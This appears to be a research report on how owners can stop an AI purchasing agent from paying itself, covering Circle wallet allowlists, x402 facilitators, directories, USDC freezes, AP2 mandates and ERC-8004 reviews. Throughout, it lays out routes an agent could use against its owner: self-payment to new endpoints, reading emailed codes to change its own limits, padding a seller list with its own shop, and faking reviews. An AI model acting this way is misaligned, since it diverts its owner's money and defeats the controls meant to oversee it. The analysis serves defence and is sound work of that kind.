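|---|---|---|
| What Circle compares with the list | The address that receives a transfer, or that gets approval to spend USDC or EURC | The contract that the wallet calls |
| Example of what an allowlist stops | Paying a seller who isn't on the list | Using an exchange or escrow contract that isn't on the list |
| What the rule leaves open | What a listed recipient does with the money | Who receives a plain transfer, or an approval |

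Either rule can be an allowlist or a blocklist. A blocklist is almost useless against self-payment, because the owner can block an address only after learning about it, and the agent can always create another.

Circle recommends setting an overall transfer limit and then a contract allowlist on every blockchain the agent uses. That is good advice against malicious contracts, but it doesn't limit who gets paid, because Circle lets plain USDC transfers through even if the USDC contract isn't on the allowlist. Under these settings, an agent could send money to a new address of its own until it reached the transfer limit. An owner worried about self-payment also needs a recipient allowlist.

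Each list also applies to only one blockchain. Circle names nine blockchains for its agent products, so an owner who wants the same payees on every chain may have to enter them nine times.

### A wallet with three approved sellers

Suppose the company from the opening example puts its fifty dollars in a Circle wallet on Base. It sets caps of 1 USDC per transaction, 5 a day, 20 a week and 50 a month. It also sets a recipient allowlist of three addresses, belonging to a market-data company, a news archive and a weather service. The agent then makes four requests, and the payments among them are ordinary USDC transfers.

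| Request | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the weather service 0.02 USDC | Circle sends the payment | The recipient is on the list and the amount is within all four caps |
| Pay a new address 0.02 USDC | Circle refuses | The address is not on the recipient allowlist |
| Call a contract the owner has never approved | Circle refuses only if the owner has also set a contract allowlist | The recipient allowlist doesn't cover contract calls in general |
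| Add a fourth recipient | Nothing changes until someone enters an emailed code | Circle requires a code for every change to the rules |

The first payment goes through even if the weather service sends no data. The second payment is also within the caps, so only the list stops it. Circle doesn't have to find out who controls the new address, because it only checks whether the address is one of the three on the list.

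The company's settings so far wouldn't stop the contract call, but they would still protect its USDC. A contract normally needs the wallet's approval before it can take tokens, and the recipient allowlist covers approvals. With a contract allowlist, Circle would also refuse the call.

An x402 payment differs from these transfers because the wallet signs a message and a facilitator submits it. Circle says its spending limits cover x402 payments. Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, says the recipient and contract lists cover them too, but Circle's account of the recipient rule mentions only transfers and approvals. A signed authorisation is an instruction to transfer USDC, so Circle probably checks it against the recipient list. An owner should still make sure, which they could do by creating a second address, leaving it off the list, and having the agent's wallet try to pay it one cent through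 x402. The test has to use real money, because Circle doesn't apply these rules on test networks.

### Who can change the list

The list is useful only if the agent can't edit it. Each time someone sets or removes a rule, Circle emails a one-time code to the owner's login address. An agent with an open session can therefore spend money but can't change the rules by itself.

This protection fails if the agent can read the codes sent to the owner's email, because anyone who has them can log in and change the spending policies. Circle therefore warns owners never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email. But reading email is one of the things people most want an assistant to do. Owners who want this can register the wallet to a separate mailbox that the agent can't open.

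It also matters who types the command. Circle's *Skill* on spending policies, another file of instructions for agents, tells the agent to confirm the new limits with the owner, run the command, ask the owner for the code and enter it. Unless the email lists the limits, the owner has to trust that the agent entered the ones it described. Under the skills.sh instructions, the owner runs the command in their own terminal, which is safer because the owner types the addresses and the agent never handles the code.

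The owner can't edit an existing list, so adding a seller means removing the custom rules for that blockchain and setting them again. If the company had a recipient list and a contract list on Base, adding a fourth seller would take three codes, one for the removal and one for each list. After the removal, the wallet would have no list on Base until the owner set a new one. If the company had set its caps for Base alone, the removal would delete them too, and the monthly limit would rise from 50 USDC to the default of 100.

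The owner should stop the agent before removing its rules. Circle advises writing down the current rules first, then restoring and checking them before the agent resumes spending.

### What an entry on the list proves

Allowlists in Circle's rules can name only wallet addresses and contracts, not websites or companies. An owner who wants to approve a website needs a check in the software that makes the web requests, and approving a company requires someone to connect its name to an address or a site.

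| What the list names | What a match proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet address | The money goes to whoever holds the key to that address | Who holds the key, or what they supplied |
| Contract | The wallet is calling a particular program | Who ends up with the money |
| Web domain | The request went to a site under that name | Which wallet gets the money, or who owns the site |
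| Legal entity | Someone has identified a person or firm behind the seller | That the firm is independent of the agent or the people who run it |

The choice between an address list and a domain list depends partly on how the seller collects payment. An address list blocks honest sellers who keep changing wallets, such as those who use Stripe's one-time deposit addresses. A domain list lets them through, but its protection depends on the site's security.

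An owner can combine the two and allow a purchase only if it comes from api.example.com and the payTo address is one the seller gave the owner. An agent would then have to control both the site and the wallet to pay itself. The owner would have to update the list whenever a seller changed wallets, which is manageable for a few sellers but not for hundreds.

A legal name is the most useful entry if something goes wrong, because it tells the owner whom to contact, report or sue. It is also the hardest to check automatically, since the USDC contract records only addresses and balances.

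### Why a closed list works

Researchers had to trace money from wallet to wallet to link payers with payees on Base. An owner with an allowlist doesn't have to recognise the agent's address, because the agent can't directly pay an endpoint it created after the owner wrote the list. Splitting the money into smaller payments or setting up a hundred endpoints doesn't get around this.

In the fifty-dollar example, a cap of $50 a month lets the agent send itself $50. A recipient allowlist that the agent can't change prevents it from sending any money directly to a new address.

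The allowlist doesn't rule out indirect payments, because an approved recipient can pass money on. If one of the three approved sellers were a marketplace where anyone could offer a service, the company would in effect have approved every seller on it, and the agent could become one of them. A strict list would include only companies that sell their own data.

Circle documents other limits on what its rules cover:

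- The rules apply only to Circle's agent wallets. The same command-line program can also use a wallet imported from a private key, and Circle says that such a wallet bypasses its spending policies, sanctions screening and audit logs.
- Circle checks only requests that go through Circle. If the wallet approved a spender before the owner set the rules, that approval still stands, and the spender can use it without any check.
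- Each wallet has its own rules, and a user can have up to five agent wallets. An owner who funds a second wallet has to set the lists again.

An owner can deal with most of this by setting the rules before putting any money in the wallet, as Stablecoin Insider recommends. The agent's computer should also hold no other wallet with money in it.

### What a recipient rule covers in a pooled payment

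Circle Gateway, a service for very small payments, complicates the recipient allowlist. The buyer deposits USDC in a contract once and can then pay many different sellers from that balance. In x402's batch settlement, by contrast, each deposit is for a single seller. Circle describes the steps:

1. The buyer deposits USDC in the Gateway contract.
2. When a seller asks for payment, the buyer signs a message that authorises Gateway to move money from the buyer's balance to the seller.
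3. Gateway checks the signature, locks the money and credits the seller's pending balance. The seller can then send the data without waiting for the blockchain.
4. Gateway later combines many payments and settles them in one blockchain transaction.

A payment can be as small as a millionth of a dollar because thousands of payments share one network fee. Circle estimates that a payment has to be at least about a cent to be worth settling separately.

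Circle says that most x402 services need a Gateway balance. Circle's *Skill* on paying for x402 services says that the command-line program picks Gateway first if a seller accepts both methods. The *Skill* also encourages agents to deposit money around the time of their first purchase, but suggests a limit of about half of what the wallet holds.

Circle's rules clearly cover the deposit. In a direct deposit, the wallet approves the Gateway contract to take some USDC and then calls that contract. A contract allowlist has to include both the USDC and Gateway contracts, and a recipient allowlist should need to include Gateway, since it is the approved spender. The approval also counts towards the caps. With the company's limit of 1 USDC per transaction, the agent could deposit at most 1 USDC at a time, enough for 100 one-cent purchases.

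Those 100 purchases could go to 100 different sellers, none of them among the three the company approved. The only payee in the deposit is Gateway, but Circle's *How-to* on signing payments shows that each later message contains the seller's wallet address, in the same "to" field as an ordinary x402 payment. Circle could therefore check the seller against the recipient list before the wallet signs, but its documentation of the rules doesn't specify whether it does.

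Other designs have a place for such a check. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* describes rules that apply to every signing request, for messages as well as transactions. Circle also lets a smart contract wallet apply its own conditions, such as an address list, before it authorises a Gateway action, so a company with blockchain developers could write its own check there.

Without such a check, an owner should assume that adding Gateway to the allowlist approves every seller who accepts Gateway payments. The agent itself could be one of those sellers, because Circle's *Nanopayments for agents* calls the service "permissionless", meaning users don't need Circle's approval to take part. The caps would still limit the loss, because Circle counts money toward them when the agent deposits it.

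Pooled payments are also harder to check afterwards because Gateway records only the net change in each balance. If the agent paid a seller 5 USDC and that seller paid a supplier 5 USDC in the same batch, the blockchain would show the agent's balance falling by 5 and the supplier's rising by 5, and the seller would not appear. To find out whom the agent had paid, its owner would need Circle's records or the agent's own logs.

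The signatures also last longer. In the x402 specification's example, a signed payment expires after about a minute, but Gateway requires the signature to stay valid for at least three days so that there is time to include the payment in a batch. If an owner tightened the rules on Monday, a payment signed on Sunday could still go through on Tuesday.

The strictest choice is to leave Gateway off the recipient list. Circle also offers faster deposits through Eco, but it says these go to a single-use address and are subject to recipient rules. The owner can't list that address in advance, so a recipient allowlist should block these deposits too. The agent could then buy only from sellers who take ordinary x402 payments, and Circle says most sellers don't.

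### The cost of approving every seller

A recipient allowlist conflicts with the purpose of these protocols. Circle invites developers to "make every endpoint a storefront" with no signup flows, and its long-term vision is for agents to discover services, decide what to buy and pay for it without help. In July 2026 it opened the Agent Marketplace, a catalogue that agents can search by category, blockchain or price without an account. An agent restricted by an allowlist could find a cheaper weather service there but couldn't buy from it until a person had approved the address.

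That approval costs far more than most of the purchases. If someone who earns $30 an hour takes five minutes to look up the seller and enter the codes, the check costs $2.50, the price of 250 one-cent requests. That is reasonable for a weather feed the agent buys every hour, since it makes 250 purchases in under eleven days, but not for a single article it needs once.

Most sellers in Coinbase's Bazaar had earned less than $10 by June 2026, so most owners would probably lose little for now by limiting their agents to a closed list of a few established sellers. They would lose more if the number of useful sellers grew.

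An owner could use Circle's catalogue as an allowlist, but would have to copy the addresses into the wallet's rules, which have no setting for "anyone in the marketplace". Circle screens every listing against sanctions and checks that the service works, which helps an agent avoid dead or illegal sellers. Neither check shows that the seller is independent of the buyer, so an agent's own endpoint could pass both.

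A better compromise is to use two wallets. The company could put $45 in one with a recipient allowlist and $5 in another without one, which the agent would use to try new sellers. The agent could then pay at most $5 directly to a new endpoint of its own. It couldn't refill the second wallet from the first, because the second wallet's address wouldn't be on the allowlist, so a person would have to add the money. Before adding another $5, that person could check who received the last $5 and add any seller worth keeping to the allowlist.

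## Facilitators, directories and token issuers: what intermediaries can refuse or freeze

An owner who lets an agent try new sellers, even with only $5, relies on someone else to notice a bad one. The acquirer does that for card payments. x402 has no acquirer, but a few companies still stand between the payer and the payee. A facilitator usually submits the payment, a directory may have listed the seller, and Circle controls the USDC contract. An exchange and a bank are involved later if the recipient wants dollars. Any of them can refuse to do its part, but usually because an address or a person already has a bad record, which an address that an agent created this morning does not have.

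### A few companies submit most payments

A facilitator seems a good place for a check because it handles each payment before the money moves, and a few companies handle most payments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, studied 15 facilitators that together carry 99% of x402 transactions. They took these totals from x402scan:

| Facilitator | Payments | Value |
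|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 77.2 million | $26.9 million |
| PayAI | 33.0 million | $4.6 million |
| Dexter | 24.1 million | $4.6 million |
| Daydreams | 11.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Heurist | 8.0 million | $0.03 million |
| The other ten together | 2.8 million | $2.3 million |

Coinbase has about half of the payments and two-thirds of the value, but its share may be shrinking. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 32.7% in mid-May 2026, with Dexter at 24.7% and PayAI at 13.5%. The two counts may cover different blockchains or periods, so the fall could be smaller than it looks.

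Of the 53,576 seller addresses that Wang and colleagues examined, only 3,629 had used more than one facilitator. They consider this reliance on a single facilitator a weakness, since a fault at a large one would affect thousands of sellers. The same reliance helps with screening, because if Coinbase, Dexter and PayAI all refused an address, its holder would lose access to the facilitators that handle about 71% of the traffic.

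The seller alone chooses the facilitator, by putting its web address in the server's settings. An agent selling to itself would therefore pick the company that checks its payments. Card merchants choose their acquirer too, but every acquirer risks losing money on a bad merchant, so a seller that one acquirer rejects is likely to have trouble with the next.

According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, some enterprises will probably run private facilitators with their own identity checks. A company could do this for sellers it knows, but it couldn't make an outside seller join. A seller can also settle its own payments, as Coinbase notes, and settling a $50 payment on Base would then cost it less than a cent in network fees.

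### What Coinbase's screening looks for

Besides its sanctions check, Coinbase runs transaction screening (also called KYT, for "know your transaction"), which checks addresses for known risks. Coinbase declines payments to sanctioned addresses. When it extended the service to Polygon, it said it also declines payments to addresses associated with "other high-risk categories".

This works against someone whose address has a history, such as a thief moving stolen tokens. It does little against an agent that pays a new address from a wallet its owner funded honestly, since neither address looks suspicious.

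Facilitators have also let through payments from an address to itself. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* reports that these payments made up a fifth of its record and that known facilitators submitted all of them. Comparing two fields in the signed message would have identified every one.

A facilitator can see more than the public ledger shows, including which customer's account asked for the settlement. For each service in its Bazaar catalogue, Coinbase also publishes the number of calls and the number of different payers over the past 30 days. It could use these figures to hold payments to a seller with thousands of calls and one customer, but an honest programmer whose weather feed has only one customer would look the same.

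Coinbase's prices leave little money for investigating such cases. The first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month are free, and each one after that costs a seller $0.001. If the agent with fifty dollars paid itself a cent at a time within one month, Coinbase would earn

(5,000 − 1,000) × $0.001 = $4.

A facilitator would earn nothing from a $50 payment if the seller was still within the free allowance. A five-minute check like the one an owner makes before approving a seller would cost $2.50, or the fees on 2,500 payments. The facilitator usually pays the network fee as well. In the data Wang and colleagues collected from Base and Solana, those fees totaled about $202,000 for 120 million payments, or roughly $0.0017 each at January 2026 prices. With no chargebacks to cover, a facilitator has little reason to spend more on checks, and it probably can't afford more than an automatic one.

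### Fifteen facilitators and eight rules

Wang and colleagues also tested how well facilitators check that payments are valid and settle them. They wrote eight security rules and a tool that tests whether a facilitator follows them, without access to its code. The researchers controlled both the buyer's wallet and the seller's. The tool first sent a valid payment to learn which features the facilitator supported, then sent altered payments that the facilitator should refuse. It compared the facilitator's replies with what had happened on the blockchain.

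Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and there were 49 violations in all:

| What a facilitator should do | Facilitators that failed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Reject a payment that doesn't match the seller's terms | 1 |
| Reject a payment that the payer didn't authorise | 1 |
| Reject an authorisation that has expired | 3 |
| Report success only after the payment has settled | 1 |
| Reject payments that can't settle or are too small to be worth settling | 14 |
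| Limit the network fees it will pay | 6 |
| Repeat its checks just before submitting | 14 |
| Submit only transactions whose effects it expects and allows | 9 |

The researchers derived four classes of attack from these failures: free shopping, in which a seller goes unpaid; asset theft, in which a facilitator loses its own money; service denial, in which sellers can't serve their customers; and gas abuse, in which a facilitator pays for more network computing than the purchase needs.

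They report 31 vulnerabilities but fully demonstrated only six: two of free shopping, three of gas abuse and one of asset theft. For the other 25 they had what they call high-risk evidence. They did not fully demonstrate these because doing so would have meant draining facilitators' funds or taking services from real sellers without paying. They were right to stop there, but it makes 31 an estimate. The results also date from early 2026, and by 6 February Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six distinct vulnerabilities between them and fixed some.

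Facilitators and sellers bear most of these losses, and the owner of a buying agent bears few, because a facilitator can't take more than the buyer signed for. But Wang and colleagues point out that a dishonest facilitator could still misreport whether a payment had settled, or reject or delay valid payments.

None of the eight rules covers who controls the payee, so a facilitator that passed every test would still settle an agent's payment to itself. The rule on tiny payments would help most. If the 14 facilitators that broke it refused amounts below the cost of settling them, an operator could no longer inflate its payment count with transfers of almost nothing, though one-cent payments would still pass. The study also leaves out facilitators that collude with a seller, which would be an owner's main worry if an agent could settle its own sales.

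### What a directory listing requires

Directories help agents find sellers. A seller doesn't need a listing to get paid, so a directory can block payments only if the owner's software refuses to pay unlisted sellers.

Coinbase's Bazaar directory would be a weak checkpoint. According to Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)*, there is no registration form. Coinbase adds an endpoint to the catalogue after one successful paid call through its own facilitator, provided the endpoint has a public web address, a proper 402 reply and a machine-readable description, which Coinbase's TypeScript toolkit writes automatically. Few people will know about an endpoint before it is listed, so the first buyer will often be the seller, who can qualify by making a harmless payment to itself.

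Coinbase also removes any service that goes 30 days without a settled payment. This clears out dead endpoints, but it gives an honest seller without customers a reason to keep buying from itself to stay listed. A monthly one-cent payment between two linked wallets may just be a seller doing this.

Coinbase separately features a selection of services. To qualify, an endpoint must take live payments, be available at least 99% of the time over 30 days, pass regular health checks and have a full description. Coinbase then chooses among the qualifying endpoints by service quality, category and fit. Like AWS's selection, this process doesn't establish who owns a service.

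Within the general catalogue, Coinbase ranks results by relevance, description quality, recent calls and the number of different payers. It ranks services on shared temporary domains lower and limits how many results one domain can fill. Sellers can still manipulate what agents choose. In tests reported in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026), agents picked one specially written listing 71.8% of the time.

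Other facilitators also run catalogues. The x402 documentation lists PayAI's catalogue alongside Coinbase's, and Binance's *B402 Bazaar* describes a service that typically lists an endpoint 30 to 60 seconds after its first confirmed payment.

Circle's Agent Marketplace is stricter. Sellers submit their web address, payout wallet and a short description, and Circle's staff review each application by hand before listing the seller. This makes Circle's process the closest to merchant onboarding among these directories' ordinary listings, though Circle plans to automate it. Circle also keeps repeating its sanctions and health checks on the 600 or more services in the catalogue, and drops sellers that fail. It doesn't guarantee the performance or availability of third-party services, and leaves users to judge the risks.

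An owner could use a directory's statistics to limit where the agent spends. Anyone can look up in the Bazaar which services' payments go to a particular address and how many different payers each service has had. If the agent could buy only from services with at least 20 recent payers, it could not pay an endpoint it had just set up. It could create more wallets to pass as customers, but it would have to pay from them, and a wallet provider could make that hard by limiting the agent to approved payees or a single wallet. The rule would also shut out honest newcomers, as Hodge's ten-buyer screen does.

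### Circle's power to block an address

The USDC contract blocks transfers to or from any address on a list that Circle controls. This applies whichever facilitator the seller uses, if any, so Circle is the only intermediary that sellers taking USDC directly cannot avoid.

Under its published policy, Circle may block an address to protect the security of the USDC network, for example when someone steals a key that can create new tokens, or to meet a legal requirement. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* points out that the terms of use also let Circle block addresses that it decides, "in its sole discretion", may have a connection with illegal activity. Circle has chosen not to use this broader power.

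The Centre consortium, which then governed USDC, first blocked an address in 2020. According to The Block, it acted at the request of law enforcement, and any such decision needed a majority of its three-person board. Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* reports that the address held 100,000 USDC. It estimates that the blocked list has since grown to about 372 addresses holding roughly $110 million, an average of about $296,000 each, or almost 6,000 times the fifty dollars in the opening example.

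### How quickly a freeze comes

On 1 April 2026, hackers emptied Drift, a trading platform on Solana. Fortune (2026) reported that they were probably working for North Korea, and that they converted the proceeds into USDC before moving them off Solana. According to Unchained, they sent tens of millions of dollars through Circle's own service for transfers between blockchains, over several hours during the US working day. Circle didn't freeze the USDC, although one researcher said the hackers held it for one to three hours before converting it.

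Hackers stole more than $295 million and got away with $230 million of it, while smaller companies froze some of the rest (DL News, 2026). A former Drift trader has sued Circle for doing nothing. Circle's chief strategy officer, Dante Disparte, replied that the company can act only on legal orders (Okoth, 2026, *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC*). According to Bankless, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said much the same at a conference in Seoul, though he mentioned law enforcement as well as courts. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that New York prosecutors described a narrower practice, telling US senators that Circle had refused law enforcement requests made without a court order.

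Circle has some reason to be cautious about freezing wallets. In a sealed civil case in New York, it froze 16 wallets that unrelated businesses used for everyday payments. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* reported that it later unfroze one, which held 130,966 USDC and had links to the site Goated.com. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* says another was the contract of a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. AMLBot, which does blockchain analysis itself, blames tracing software that treated shared infrastructure as a linked wallet. The researchers who looked for self-payment on Base left exchanges out of their wallet clusters to avoid the same mistake. If Circle froze addresses whenever a buyer complained of self-payment, it would surely freeze those of some honest sellers.

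### What the GENIUS Act adds

The GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins signed on 18 July 2025, makes the power to freeze compulsory. As AMLBot summarises it, an issuer must be able to freeze its tokens when it receives a lawful court order. *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a law firm's guide, reproduces the statutory definition of a "lawful order". It has four parts that matter here:

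- A court or an authorised federal agency issues it.
- It requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins.
- It specifies the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity".
- The law allows for review or appeal.

A letter from a company that suspects its own agent would not qualify. The company would have to work out which address received the money, then persuade a court or an agency to act. That could be worthwhile for a large theft, but an hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than the fifty dollars. Meanwhile, the agent could move the tokens in seconds. A freeze only holds the money at the blocked address, so the owner would need a further step, such as a seizure, to get it back.

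The rules under the Act could change some of this. Anderson (2026), in *Circle Defends USDC Freezing Powers After $270M Drift Protocol Exploit*, reported in April that the US Treasury was still working on them and that Circle was calling for faster legal procedures. A procedure that took hours could have helped Drift's customers, but it would help the company with the missing fifty dollars much less, because someone would first have to notice the loss and identify the address.

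### Dollars, and what USDC buys without them

Identity checks apply again when someone converts USDC to ordinary money. The exchange that buys the USDC has a customer on record, and the bank transfer goes to a named account. According to CryptoSlate, Circle may suspend accounts at its discretion on Circle Mint, its own service for exchanging USDC and dollars, and may restrict redemptions there when the law or a court order requires it.

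Some sellers meet these checks earlier. Coinbase lets them receive x402 payments at any address they control, such as a Coinbase Business account or a wallet whose key only they hold. A business account links the address to a named customer from the start, much as Stripe's review does for its sellers. With a self-held wallet, nobody asks for a name until the holder tries to sell the USDC.

This is an obstacle for someone who uses an agent to steal an employer's money, because that person probably wants dollars. It may not affect an agent acting for itself. CoinGecko's *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)* offers cryptocurrency prices for stablecoin payments with no account or API key, though it labels the service experimental. Firecrawl also accepts USDC, as do the hundreds of services in Circle's marketplace.

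It is less clear how easily an agent could buy the computing it runs on. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* gave the example of an agent paying for each session of a web browser running on a remote server, but this was an illustration of what the protocol could do, not a product on sale. If an agent found a seller, fifty dollars would cover the computing for only about 22 questions like those in Chen and colleagues' tests.

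### Who could stop the first payment

Suppose the agent makes its first one-cent purchase from an endpoint it set up that morning, with a new receiving address.

| Intermediary | When it can act | What it acts on | What happens to the one-cent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Before settlement | Sanctions lists and known high-risk addresses | It goes through |
| Directory | Before the purchase, if the owner's software requires a listing | A working endpoint and, at Circle, a manual review | The owner's software blocks it until the endpoint has a listing |
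| Circle, as issuer | At any time, in practice after a legal order | An address that someone has identified | It goes through |
| Exchange or bank | When the holder wants dollars | The identity of the account holder | It goes through, and the check never happens if the agent spends the USDC |

Only the facilitator and the directory can prevent the payment, and the directory depends on a rule that the owner has to write and enforce. Facilitators could also delay large totals that flow from one payer to one new seller, but this would catch the agent only after many purchases and would inconvenience real customers of new services. To refuse the first cent, an intermediary would have to know who controls the new address, which the address itself doesn't show.

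## Signed mandates and agent registries: proving who a payee is

A blockchain address doesn't show who controls it, so some developers have tried to supply that information separately. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the user allowed, which can name the permitted sellers. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, lists agents in public registries where customers can leave reviews. A buyer can learn more about a seller from either, but neither shows whether the agent making a payment also controls the seller.

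### What a mandate contains

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The current version is 0.2. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, not a language model, has to do all the checking.

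A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the credential provider (the company that supplies the user's means of payment, such as a digital wallet) and sometimes the card network.

Either kind of mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorises one finished order. Users who are present when the agent buys sign closed mandates themselves. Users who want the agent to buy later, unattended, sign open mandates that set conditions. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it.

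The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The signature can come from a digital credential the user already holds, or the company that provides the agent can sign after the user consents in its app. AP2 requires that company to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent with the key could sign its own mandates.

An open mandate can carry these conditions:

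| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants or payees | Which sellers the agent may use |
| Line items | Which products the agent may buy, and how many |
| Amount range | The size of each payment |
| Budget | The total over repeated payments |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times |
| Payment instruments and initiation services | Which card or account the agent may use, and which companies may start the payment |
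| Execution date | When the payment may happen |
| Reference | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to |

A mandate can also have an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish. If the user leaves out the optional list of sellers, the agent can buy from anyone.

### A $199 pair of shoes

In AP2's sample purchase, a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The open mandates let the agent buy one pair from a shop called Demo Merchant for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds the shoes there for $199. The table compares that purchase with one in which the agent tries to buy from a shop it controls.

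| Step | Buying from Demo Merchant | Buying from the agent's own shop |
|---|---|---|
| The shop signs the order | Demo Merchant signs | The agent signs, acting as the shop |
| The agent signs the closed mandates | They name Demo Merchant | They name the agent's shop |
| The credential provider compares the open and closed payment mandates | The payee is on the list and the price is under $200, so it releases a payment token | The payee is not on the list, so it refuses and returns a signed error receipt |
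| The shop compares the checkout mandates | The shop and the shoes match | The agent's shop can skip this check, but it has no token to collect with |
| The shop's processor checks the payment mandates | They match, and the payment goes through | There is no payment to process |

The merchant's check is worthless when the agent is the merchant, so the credential provider's refusal is the one that matters. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets one party play several or all of the roles, and the company behind a shopping agent may run its own credential provider. The refusal is reliable only if the agent can't influence the credential provider.

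Even an independent credential provider needs to know where the money is going. AP2 describes a merchant with an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website, but doesn't require a wallet address. The agent could therefore name "Demo Merchant" in the mandate and put its own address in a stablecoin payment. To catch this, the provider would need a reliable record of Demo Merchant's addresses, like the one an owner needs for a recipient allowlist.

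### Attaching a mandate to an x402 payment

AP2 connects to x402 through an extension to Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents. With the extension, one agent can ask another for payment and receive a signed x402 authorisation in reply. Coinbase's *Google Agentic Payments Protocol + x402* describes a demonstration for the retailer Lowe's in which an agent researched products, checked inventory and paid, all from one prompt. According to the website TensorFeed, version 0.2 of the extension lets x402 serve as the payment step inside a larger protocol such as AP2.

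T402's *AP2 Integration*, documentation for a related protocol, has a sample message of this type. It contains the network, the amount, the buyer's signed authorisation and the name of the selling agent, "weather-agent". The blockchain receives only the payment, not the name, and the USDC contract will carry out any valid transfer with or without a mandate.

The wallet provider, which would be the credential provider in AP2's terms, therefore has to check the mandate before it signs. An agent with its own wallet key can make an ordinary x402 payment without using AP2.

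Suppose the company with the fifty-dollar agent uses AP2 and signs an open mandate for up to one cent per payment, 5,000 payments and a $50 budget. (AP2 records payments in whole cents, so it can't exactly represent the tenth-of-a-cent prices that some sellers charge.) If the mandate doesn't list any payees, the agent can pay itself 5,000 times, and every payment will pass. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, but here they would be evidence that the company had authorised the payments.

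A list of payees would help, but AP2 has the agent draft the mandate and the user approve it. An agent could propose three data sellers, including one it controls, and the user would see three plausible names. The company should write the list itself, or at least find out who each seller is before signing.

### What an ERC-8004 entry records

ERC-8004 is for agents that have not dealt with each other before. Its registries have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, and other blockchains have their own copies. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes three: an identity registry, a reputation registry for customers' feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. The validation registry would be the most useful of the three to an owner who doubts that a seller supplied anything. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no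 working copy of it on the three blockchains studied up to 13 May.

An identity entry is a numbered token owned by a wallet address. It can link to a file with the agent's name, description, endpoints and supported methods of building trust. The entry can include a payout address, which starts as the owner's address. To change it, the owner needs a signature from the new wallet. CryptoSlate points out that this stops an attacker from swapping in another payment address while keeping the agent's reputation.

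Anyone with a wallet can create an entry. The simplest registration function takes no information, not even a name, and the owner can add the file later. The owner can also transfer the entry to someone else. The registry then clears the payout address, but the reviews are tied to the agent's number, so a buyer would presumably acquire the agent's reputation too.

The registry entry shows that whoever registered the agent controlled a key, but not who they were or whether they hold other keys. Linking entries that belong to the same owner is hard even for an honest owner who wants to do it, and a dishonest owner has no reason to try. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking entries, describes its author's own agent, which is registered on three blockchains. The agent has three identities and three reputation scores, and nothing on any of the blockchains proves that they belong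 to the same agent.

### Reviews for less than a cent

Customers rate an agent by sending a score to the reputation registry, with optional labels for what the score measures. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from addresses the owner has authorised to manage the entry. The owner can get round this by using a second address, as with x402's same-address payments.

One published version of ERC-8004 required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. Quicknode's sample code for the live contract has no field for this authorisation. The requirement wouldn't prevent self-payment, because the agent would authorise its own reviewers.

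Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the registry | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one live endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
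| Median cost of faking a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

By these percentages, about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had something a customer could use. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents. The total had grown to more than 550,000 by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), but May's figures suggest that this is not a count of working agents.

The shares of coordinated reviewers are less certain because they come from tracing which address first funded each reviewer's wallet, and strangers can share a funder. Zhang and colleagues, who cite these figures, call the groups "candidate" campaigns. The other evidence doesn't suggest a healthy market of independent reviewers either. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) counted 980 reviews from 197 addresses, and *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*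 found that agents rarely review each other.

Faking a reputation costs the same whoever the reviewers are. Scores use no common scale, and one review at the top of the scale lifted the typical rated agent above 90, which the researchers took as a plausible threshold for trust. If the company told its agent to buy only from sellers rated above 90, the agent could register its own endpoint on Base and review it from another address. The review would cost a fraction of a cent, on top of the cost of registering.

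More than 98% of the reviews had no declared proof of payment and no link to a task. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive in general, but it would do little to stop an agent that pays its own endpoint, because that agent has real payments to show and gets the money back through the endpoint.

### Capping the loss instead

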